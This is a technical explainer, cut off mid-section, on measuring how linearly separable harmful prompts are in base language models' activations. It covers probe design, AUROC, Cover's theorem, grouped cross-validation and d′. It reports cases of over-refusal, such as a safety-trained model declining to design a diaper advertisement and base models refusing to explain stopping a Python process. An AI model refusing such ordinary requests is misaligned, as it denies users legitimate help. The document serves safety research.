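# Measuring how separable harmful content is in base-model activations

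## What separability means and why it is measured in base models

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The chatbots most people use have also gone through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation, and any other methods the developer uses to make the model follow instructions but refuse some requests.

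Separability is how cleanly a model's activations for harmful texts separate from its activations for harmless ones. To measure it, a researcher runs both kinds of text through the model and compares the resulting activation vectors. In a base model, the result describes what pretraining alone produced, which matters partly because cleaner separation may make the model easier to align later. But "cleanly" can refer to several different claims and "harmful" to several different labels, and it is rarely clear from a single published score which claim and which label apply.

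### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, in a mid-sized model a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

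h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector once the attention term is in. The running sum is the residual stream. The attention term comes from several attention heads working side by side, each of which brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's vector on its own.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 640 residual-stream activations, and researchers must choose which to use. Many use those at the last token, because each position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last can reflect the whole text. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, instead averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025),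 in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used the last token but recorded the output of each attention head rather than the residual stream for their main probing experiment.

### A concept as a direction

Each activation h is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For any direction w in that space, the dot product w · h gives one number per text, which measures how far the text's activation lies along w. A concept corresponds to a direction if this number is reliably higher when the concept is present. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so a single direction captures gender.

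The general form of this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that it is untestable in its usual form, because only some concepts lie along directions. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, for example, rather than along a direction. A claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the concept and the dataset.

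A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In one case from the survey, researchers fitted linear probes (linear classifiers that take a model's frozen activations as input) to a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes on the same network reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black stone or white stone" and 99% when they were "my stone or your stone". "Harmful" is a far less precise label than "black stone", so a poor score for harm may reflect the labels more than the model.

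The simplest candidate for a harm direction is the difference-in-means direction, the mean activation of the harmful examples minus the mean activation of the harmless ones. A probe instead fits weights to find a direction, which may differ from the difference in means. More basically, a single concept can have two different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a concept from the vector that best reads it out, with "cat" and "happy" as its example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". Reading along (1, 0) mixes the two up, because "cat" scores 1 but "happy" also scores 0.6. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives "cat" a score of 1 and "happy" a score of 0, so the best readout direction for "cat" is different from the direction that represents it.

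### Four claims behind one score

Harmful and harmless examples are linearly separable if there is a direction w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for the activation vector h of every harmful example and negative for that of every harmless one. Geometrically, a plane has all the harmful points on one side and all the harmless points on the other. Papers also use the term loosely for any case where a linear classifier does well.

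The literal definition is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. In d dimensions, a plane can divide d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on) into any two groups. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) probed Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, with 600 prompts. With so few prompts in so many dimensions, a dividing plane would almost certainly exist even if the prompts had been labelled harmful or harmless at random. The interesting claims about separability are stronger than this and require different measures.

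| Claim | Measures that bear on it |
|---|---|
| A plane divides these particular examples | Fit on the training examples; margin and cluster statistics, which describe how wide the gap is |
| The division holds on new examples | Accuracy or AUROC on examples the probe never saw; control tasks with arbitrary labels, which expose memorising |
| The division follows harm and not something that accompanies harm | Text-only baselines; matched pairs; edits that change only the suspected correlate |
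| The model uses the division | Steering and ablation, which change the activations and record what happens to the output |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A layer-by-layer profile repeats one of these measures at each layer.

Testing on new examples deals with the coin-toss problem. The Llama-3-8B probe, for instance, was tested with five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four fifths of the prompts, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing. But the held-out prompts still share the dataset's sources and style, which prompts from a different dataset may not. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a decision threshold that works for harmful requests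 on one dataset does not carry over to another.

A perfect held-out score does not establish what the probe has picked up, as Klein shows with a short proof. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 or 0 for another attribute that tends to come with it, such as violent vocabulary in the case of harm. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every harmful text above every harmless one, since the second gives harmful texts 1 or 1.5 and harmless texts 0 or 0.5. Both therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only T + 0.5N changes when the vocabulary changes and the harm does not.

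Klein's experiments show that this happens in practice, though they tested concepts other than harm. One experiment trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which gender matched occupation 90% of the time. Sixty-five probes tied statistically for the best AUROC. Swapping only the gender in a biography shifted their scores by between 9% and 42% of the gap between the two occupations. Most of the systematic shift disappeared when the training data was balanced.

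Datasets of harmful prompts can lead to the same error. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used 600 prompts for Llama-3-8B, half of them harmful prompts from AdvBench and half benign prompts from the Alpaca instruction set, and cautions that a probe could rely on source, topic or phrasing. In practice, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that only sound harmful in an independent set.

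A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the model, and that the probe's success doesn't involve the model's own predictions. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish forming a representation from using it, and Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that must both predict the concept and affect behaviour that involves it.

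*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap for a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the activations into many small components. It then ranked the components by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for components that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

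A model can also use information that probes barely detect. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A low separability score for harm is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use information about harm. It also means that one of the four claims can be true when the one before it is false.

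### Three things labelled "harmful"

Some datasets label toxic text, such as a forum post that calls an ethnic minority vermin. Text is toxic because of its words and what they express, whether or not it asks for anything. Li and colleagues take their toxicity labels from ToxiGen, a dataset in which people marked statements as toxic or not, and use Perspective API's definition of toxicity. Perspective API is a service that scores comments for abuse.

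Other datasets contain labeled requests for harmful help. *SafeTune* (2026) cites the prompt "Give instructions for how to create and spread malware", which is harmful because of what a useful answer would enable, even though it contains no insults or slurs.

Requests can also be labeled by whether an aligned model refuses them, in which case the label describes the model's behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) records a case of over-refusal in which SafeLM, a model trained for safety, declined to design a diaper advertisement. Its stated reason was that it would not assist with anything about children's products.

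These can occur separately. A moderator who pastes in an abusive comment and asks whether to delete it has supplied toxic text but made a harmless request. The malware prompt is harmful but polite. The diaper request is neither toxic nor harmful, but SafeLM refused it. Models also behave differently on the same prompts. When *SafeTune* gave 137 harmful prompts to four small models, Qwen 3.5 0.8B responded harmfully to 102 and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 8.

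The network also represents harm and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then looked at where the two mismatched groups fell (harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused). At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they lay closer to other instructions the model accepted. Two probes of the same model on the same prompts could therefore measure different things, harm or refusal, if they were placed a few tokens apart.

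Zhao and colleagues then asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more informative, because a refusal direction might promote words like "No" anyway.

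All of this concerns post-trained models; *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* does not cover base models. Refusal is also harder to label in a base model, because its behaviour is not settled. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. But a base model continues text, and which requests it refuses depends on how the text has begun. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) changed only the first few tokens of the reply and got different patterns of refusal, including refusals of harmless requests such as how to stop a Python process.

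Refusals can also come from the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant politely declines, and added them to the pretraining corpus. A model trained on such a corpus is still a base model by the usual definition, though its refusals reflect a deliberate choice by its developers. A researcher who wants the refusal label for a base model has to take it from a particular aligned model, and ought to say which one. People can label toxic text and harmful requests without running any model.

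### The case for measuring before post-training

Much of the separation exists before post-training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence from probes on intermediate checkpoints that concepts related to trustworthiness are linearly separable early in pretraining. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 for separating harmful from benign prompts in three base models, and 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions.

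The measurement is of interest because Li and colleagues hypothesize that a base model is easier to align if it represents toxicity more distinctly. If the toxicity direction overlaps little with the directions of other concepts, post-training or steering (adding a vector to the activations while the model runs) can suppress toxic output with less loss of general ability. Li and colleagues tested this hypothesis on Olmo-1B models that they had pretrained with varying shares of toxic forum posts.

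That hypothesis is about separating toxic text, whereas the AUROCs for base models above are for harmful requests. A base model that separates one well may not separate the other well, and the supposed benefit for alignment may not extend to harmful requests.

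## Training and scoring a linear probe

The AUROCs for harmful requests in base models come from linear probes, which require a researcher to make half a dozen choices. Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, and the data each was trained on. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the probe and its dataset are the same for both.

One experiment documents the choices in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then tried the same probes on models derived from them. The first half, on the base models alone, went like this:

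| Step | Tsatsos's choice |
|---|---|
| Prompts | XSTest: 250 safe, 200 unsafe |
| Input format | Raw text, no chat template, no start token |
| Token position | Residual stream after one layer, averaged over the last 8 tokens |
| Scaling | Standardise each coordinate, using the training prompts |
| Classifier | Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights |
| Score | AUROC on each of 8 groups of prompts in turn, then the mean |

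### From prompts to standardised vectors

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to find chat models that refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word. They wrote 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense ("kill time"), some aim it at a harmless target (weeds in a garden), and others ask about historical events or a fictional character's password. They then made the smallest edit that would turn a safe prompt into a clearly unsafe one, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Six of the safe types have 25 unsafe contrasts each. The two discrimination types share a set of 25, as do the two privacy types, which brings the total to 200 unsafe prompts.

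This design suits a probe well because the alarming words occur in both classes. The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of just 0.728 on Tsatsos's splits. However, XSTest consists of 450 one-sentence questions written by a single team. Its labels are also judgements about what a well-calibrated model should refuse, not records of any model's behaviour, so they belong with the "harmful request" labels.

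A chat template wraps the user's text in special markers that show whose turn it is. Models learn this format in post-training, so a base model's activations at the markers are hard to interpret. Raw text avoids this problem. It also gives a base model and its post-trained versions exactly the same tokens, which makes them easier to compare, although the post-trained versions then run outside the format they were trained for. The template is sometimes worth keeping for the information it preserves. Jiao and Anderson (2026) kept it for this reason in *Agent Safety from Within*, where they built probes to detect unsafe actions by AI agents, because the label can depend on who gave an instruction and what a tool's description said.

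The chat template also adds markers that close the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that activations after these markers grouped by refusal. Raw text has no such markers, so a raw-text probe reads at or near the end of the request, which is closer to where Zhao and colleagues found activations grouped by harmfulness.

For short prompts, linear probes usually use the last token's activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared this with max-pooling, which takes a maximum over all the tokens. The last token was better at separating true from false answers and positive from negative reviews in all three of their models.

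On long texts the order can reverse. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applied probes to the reasoning a model writes before answering, to predict whether the answer would be harmful. The last token gave an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean-pooling and 0.925 for max-pooling. The last token scored lowest in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Activations varied widely from token to token in these texts, so a single position represented the whole poorly.

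Averaging has a convenient property. For a text with n tokens and activations h_1 to h_n,

w · (1/n) Σ_t h_t = (1/n) Σ_t (w · h_t)

so the score of the average activation is the average of the tokens' scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe by the right-hand side. A researcher can train on averages and afterwards look up which tokens raised the score. Max-pooling has no such identity.

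Tsatsos averages over the last 8 tokens, a compromise between using only the last token and averaging over the whole prompt. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about 8 tokens long, so for many XSTest prompts this average covers most or all of the text. Tsatsos did not tune the 8-token window. Jiao and Anderson instead used validation data from within the training set to choose between the last token and the mean, which is better practice if there is enough data to set some aside.

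Standardising replaces each coordinate h_j of the activation with

z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j

where m_j and s_j are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training prompts. The raw scales are very uneven. A few coordinates of the residual stream carry huge values, and whole models differ as well: Sadeghi and Becker put the average variance per dimension within a class at about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Most trained probes include a penalty on large weights. On raw activations the same penalty would be severe for the Llama model, where a probe needs large weights to produce a score of any size, and negligible for the Gemma model. The means and standard deviations have to come from the training prompts alone, or else the test prompts have already influenced the probe.

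### Fitting the classifier

Logistic regression converts a prompt's score into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b))

It chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ_i log(1 + e^(−y_i (w · z_i + b)))

where y_i is +1 for a harmful training prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The sum is small when the scores have the right sign and lie far from zero. The first term is the penalty, and a smaller C makes it count for more.

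If a plane separates the training prompts, doubling w and b always reduces the sum, so there is no best solution without a penalty. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of w approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. Tsatsos used C = 1, the default in the scikit-learn library, while Jiao and Anderson chose C using validation data.

A difference-in-means classifier needs no optimisation. With μ₁ and μ₀ as the mean activations of the harmful and harmless training prompts,

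w = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = −½ w · (μ₁ + μ₀)

which puts the boundary midway between the two means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used this classifier as a check on a logistic probe for true and false medical answers. Since it has no fitted weights and no penalty, a good score can't be a product of either.

The weakness of the difference-in-means direction is that it ignores how widely each class spreads. In an invented example, activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The class means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second, and the standard deviation within each class is 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. If each class is normally distributed, the difference-in-means direction (2, 1) has an AUROC of 0.81. Dividing each difference by the variance gives the direction (0.5, 4), which relies mostly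 on the second coordinate, where the classes spread less, and has an AUROC of 0.94.

The second direction is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score has a higher AUROC if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. But for a real model Σ has thousands of rows and columns, and an estimate from a few hundred prompts isn't invertible, so they add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. Standardising the coordinates first takes less computation. In the example, it also raises the AUROC of the difference in means to 0.94 because it shrinks the noisy coordinate, though it can't correct for coordinates that vary together.

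Logistic regression can make that correction because it is fitted to every training example, not only to the class means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests trying it for this reason where the means separate the classes poorly. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used both methods and a linear support vector machine, which has the same linear score but optimises the margin between the classes. With few prompts, a trained probe can also use its extra freedom to fit noise, so it makes sense to report the difference in means next to it. Tsatsos used logistic regression for the reported scores and the difference in means to choose the layer.

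### Why separating the training prompts means little

With a few hundred prompts in thousands of dimensions, a plane can almost always fit even random labels. Thomas Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) sets out the standard result, known as Cover's theorem, which gives the number of labelings a plane can fit for a given number of points and dimensions.

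Take N points in general position in d dimensions. There are 2^N ways to label them harmful or harmless, and the number of these that a plane can realise is

L(N, d) = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{d} (N−1 choose k)

Cover counted planes through the origin, for which the sum stops at d − 1. A probe also has the offset b, which acts as one more dimension. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) explain in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that appending a constant 1 to every point turns any plane into one through the origin. For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels.

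The proof is short, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives it by adding points one at a time. Every labelling that a plane could realise before the new point arrives extends to at least one labelling that includes it. It extends to two if some separating plane passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so L(N, d−1) of the old labellings extend in both ways. Therefore

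L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1)

and applying this repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, produces the sum.

For 450 prompts in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the sum includes every non-zero term and equals 2^449. Doubling it gives 2^450, the number of possible labellings, so the probe would have fit the training prompts perfectly whatever their labels were. The share of separable labellings falls to exactly one half when N = 2(d + 1), or 8,194 prompts for this model. Cover called this limit of two examples per adjustable weight the separating capacity.

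Once the number of texts exceeds the capacity, the share of labellings that a plane can realise falls sharply. A single attention head has a much smaller output than the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers. For a 64-dimensional head, the capacity is only 130 texts, and with 7,168 training texts a plane can realise about 1 in 10^2000 of the labellings. If a plane did separate all 7,168 texts, chance could not explain it, but the labels could still follow vocabulary or topic rather than harm.

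The count for 450 prompts assumes that the activations are in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei warn that this assumption usually fails for data concentrated on a low-dimensional structure, in which case fewer labellings are separable. XSTest is an extreme case because all its prompts are questions. In Llama and Qwen models, the activation at a question mark is the same for every prompt before the first layer, so a probe on the last token cannot separate any of the prompts at that stage. The result for the attention head does not need the assumption, because *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the number of separable labellings for any arrangement of points.

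Separable training prompts may also fail to determine how a new prompt is classified. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one plane that separates the training points puts it in the first class and another such plane puts it in the second. With 450 training prompts in 4,096 dimensions, every new prompt in general position is ambiguous, because a plane can separate all 451 points under any labelling. For large d, and with all separable labellings equally likely, Cover found that nearly all new points are ambiguous until the number of training points reaches the capacity. The share then falls, and is about 1% for the attention head with 7,168 texts.

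Probes trained on a few hundred prompts still do well on new ones. Two features of real problems, which Cover had set aside, explain this. Members of a class tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the plane in the middle of the gap between classes instead of picking any plane that fits. The measurement is meant to find out whether harmful prompts bunch together in a base model's activations, and only a score on new prompts can show this.

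### Accuracy, AUROC and the threshold

Accuracy is the share of held-out prompts that fall on the correct side of a threshold. For logistic regression, the natural threshold is a score of zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half. Accuracy depends on the mix of classes. A classifier that calls every prompt safe is right 56% of the time on XSTest, and would be right 90% of the time on a set with nine safe prompts for every unsafe one. An accuracy figure therefore means little without this baseline.

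AUROC is the fraction of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with a tie counting as half, so it needs no threshold. On a test set with 25 prompts of each class, an AUROC of 0.92 means that the harmful prompt scores higher in 575 of the 625 pairs, if there are no ties.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves every pair in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall sharply. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the scores −1, −2 and −3 and three harmless prompts −5, −6 and −7. Its AUROC is 1, yet at a threshold of zero it classifies all six as harmless. A threshold of −4 would classify all six correctly. Scores can easily shift like this on a new dataset. If its prompts are longer or more formal than the training prompts, all their activations may shift by roughly the same vector v, which moves every score by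 about w · v.

Tsatsos found a large effect of this kind. The threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a second benchmark, though the ranking of prompts by probe score was also worse there.

AUROC also doesn't show how wide the gap between the classes is. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, max-pooling and averaging differed by only about one point of AUROC. But the ratio the paper uses to compare typical harmful and benign scores was 139 with max-pooling and 33 with averaging, which would make max-pooling much better for choosing a threshold.

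AUROC is usually the better number to report first for a base model, since the aim is to compare representations rather than block requests. A probe that will work as a filter also needs to be scored by the share of harmful prompts it catches and the share of harmless prompts it flags, at a threshold its builders chose on other data.

### Holding out whole groups of prompts

A held-out score also depends on how the new prompts differ from the training prompts. The usual method is to split the data at random. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) did this when it scored probes for harmful responses on five folds, each with about the same share of harmful examples. On XSTest, a random split would make the test too easy. One of its types of safe prompt asks for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A probe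 trained on 20 of these 25 prompts can recognize the other five because they name a fictional character, and its AUROC rises even though it has learned nothing general about harm.

Tsatsos therefore tested each probe only on types of prompt left out of its training. XSTest has 18 types, ten safe and eight unsafe. Tsatsos merged them into eight groups, putting each safe type together with its contrasts. Six groups contain 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts each, while the discrimination and privacy groups each contain 50 safe and 25 unsafe. In each of eight rounds, Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and scored it on the eighth. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training groups.

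Safe prompts and their unsafe contrasts need to be in the same fold. If the test fold contained only the safe homonym prompts, their unsafe contrasts would still be in the training set. The probe would then learn to associate the same alarming words with the label "unsafe", making it more likely to misclassify the safe test prompts. AUROC is also undefined for a fold with only one class.

The base models scored as follows:

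| Base model | Dimensions of the residual stream | Mean AUROC over 8 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,584 | 0.878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 0.931 |

All four probes were trained on 375 to 400 prompts in at least 3,584 dimensions, which gave them far more freedom than they needed to fit their training labels. They still ranked unfamiliar types of prompt well above chance, which is good evidence for the second of the four claims behind a separability score, that the division holds on new examples. But each of the eight AUROCs compares prompts only within one group, so none compares an unsafe privacy question with a safe homonym. The averages therefore don't show whether scores are comparable across types, which a single threshold would require.

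Jiao and Anderson's results suggest that the choice of split can strongly affect a probe's score. They trained a linear probe on parts of six benchmarks of agent behaviour and tested it on the remaining parts. Its mean macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the safe and unsafe classes, was 80.7 out of 100. When they trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the mean fell to 62.6. Lower separability may not explain the whole fall. Macro-F1 depends on the classification threshold, and the best threshold may differ between benchmarks. Each benchmark also defines "unsafe" by its own safety policy.

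Grouped folds leave a problem with the error bars. From eight fold scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard 95% interval is

m ± 2.36 × s / √8

where 2.36 comes from Student's t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. The formula assumes eight independent results. But any two of the probes share six of their seven training groups, and an odd group of prompts affects the seven probes that train on it. If every pair of fold scores has correlation ρ, and the folds are otherwise alike, the true variance of the mean is (1 + 7ρ) / (1 − ρ) times what the formula assumes on average. For ρ = 0.2 that is a factor of 3, and the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. Nobody can work out the right factor from a single dataset, so Tsatsos calls the intervals "nominal" and warns that they are too narrow.

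Tsatsos relies instead on agreement between the four models and on a second set of prompts. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, since all four models were given the same 450 prompts and three of them belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The second set is more useful. For this test, Tsatsos trained each probe once on all of XSTest, then estimated the uncertainty by bootstrap. He resampled the test prompts with replacement 1,000 times, recomputed the AUROC each time and kept the middle 95% of the values. These intervals don't depend on overlapping folds, but they account only for the choice of test prompts, not training prompts. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of the four models on XSTest but last on the second set, with an AUROC of 0.669, so small differences on XSTest are a poor basis for ranking base models.

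## Margins and cluster-separation statistics

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any two models that rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one both get an AUROC of 1. Researchers therefore also use statistics that measure distance, either the width of the gap between the classes or the distance between the class means relative to the spread within each class. The number of dimensions, the number of examples and the scale of the activations affect these statistics differently, so the same data can look well separated on one and poorly separated on another.

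Suppose harmful and harmless activations form two round Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two means lie 4 apart. The best dividing plane crosses the line between the means at its midpoint, at right angles, so each mean is 2 standard deviations from the plane. The plane therefore classifies Φ(2) = 97.7% of points correctly, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUROC is 0.998, which would be an excellent result for a harm probe.

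### The support-vector margin

If one plane separates the training examples, so do infinitely many others, and all of them are 100% accurate on those examples. A support vector machine picks the plane that lies farthest from the nearest example on either side. It minimises ‖w‖ subject to

y_i (w · h_i + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

where y_i is the same ±1 label as in logistic regression. The gap between the classes is then 2/‖w‖ wide. The margin usually means half of that, 1/‖w‖, but some papers use the word for the full width.

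The margin measures the gap between the separating plane and the nearest examples, which accuracy does not capture. It is fragile because only those examples (the support vectors) determine it, and a single mislabelled prompt can narrow or close the gap. The soft-margin version allows some examples on the wrong side, with a penalty C per unit of violation. Its margin depends on C, so a paper that reports the margin has to report C as well.

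### d′ and the compression of AUROC

The discriminability index d′ ("d-prime") uses all the examples, but only their scores along one direction:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of the two classes, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. Along the line between the means, the example has a d′ of 4. Unlike accuracy, d′ has no upper limit. Moving the clouds 8 apart would double d′ but raise accuracy only from 97.7% to 99.997%.

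In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed d′ along the difference-in-means direction for 36 datasets of contrasting answers in Llama 2 7B Chat. They rescaled the scores to put the class means at −1 and +1. Two classes with equal spread then each have a standard deviation of 2/d′, so a low d′ produces two wide, overlapping distributions. Datasets with a low d′ tended to be harder to steer.

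If the scores in each class are Gaussian, d′ and AUROC carry the same information, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* derives the conversion. Draw one harmful and one harmless score at random. Their difference is Gaussian with mean m₁ − m₀ and standard deviation √(s₁² + s₀²), and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. Therefore

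AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), or d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

The derivation there assumes that both classes have the same spread. The result also holds for unequal spreads with the definition of d′ above, which averages the two variances.

| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 2.33 | 3.29 | 4.37 |

AUROC compresses differences in separability near 1. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 1.08 to d′, while an increase from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 0.62. Tsatsos tested four base models on XSTest, and their AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 correspond to d′ values of 1.65 to 2.10. Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC is 6% higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, and its d′ is 27% higher.

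Converting AUC to d′ becomes unstable when the classes are very well separated. In a test fold with 25 prompts per class, 624 correctly ordered pairs out of 625 give a d′ of 4.2, while 625 out of 625 give an infinite d′. Computing d′ from the means and standard deviations of the scores is safer in such cases. The conversion also assumes that the scores are Gaussian within each class, which one can check with a histogram.

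### Two ratios with nearly the same formula

Other statistics use the whole activation rather than its score along one direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the within-class covariance matrices, and the trace Tr adds up the variances of all the dimensions. They found that this ratio predicts the effect of steering better than the three other statistics they tried. In the example it is 16/(4,096 + 4,096), or about 0.002.

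Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, use a "Fisher discriminant ratio" with the same numerator. Their denominator averages the variances over the dimensions instead of adding them up:

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (mean variance of class 1 + mean variance of class 0)

For the same two clouds, this gives 16/(1 + 1) = 8. The two ratios always differ by a factor of d, the number of dimensions, which here is 4,096. Textbooks also use "Fisher ratio" for (m₁ − m₀)²/(s₁² + s₀²) along a single direction, which equals d′²/2. It is also 8 in this example, but only because the clouds are round. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the variance along the line between the means can be far from the average over all directions.

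The trace-based ratio also depends on the width of the model. Two clouds with a d′ of 4 have a ratio of 0.0022 in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.0016 in the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, although a plane separates them equally well in both. A narrower model can therefore score higher just because it is narrower, so the ratio is more useful for comparing layers or datasets within one model.

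### Silhouette, Davies–Bouldin index and class overlap

The silhouette comes from cluster analysis, where it measures how well each point fits its own group. For example i, let a_i be the mean distance to the other members of its class and b_i the mean distance to the members of the other class. Then

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

and the silhouette of the dataset is the average of s_i, which lies between −1 and 1. A common rule of thumb calls values above 0.5 reasonable and values below 0.25 very weak.

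By that rule the two clouds have no structure, even though a plane separates them with 97.7% accuracy. The difference between two points from the same cloud has a variance of 2 in each of the 4,096 dimensions, so they lie about √8,192 = 90.51 apart. Points from different clouds lie about √(8,192 + 16) = 90.60 apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.09/90.60, or about 0.001. The silhouette is this low because distance adds up differences from every dimension, and the one direction that separates the classes contributes little to the total. The same separation would give a silhouette of about 0.25 in 10 dimensions and 0.04 in 100.

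For two classes, the Davies–Bouldin index is

DB = (S₁ + S₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

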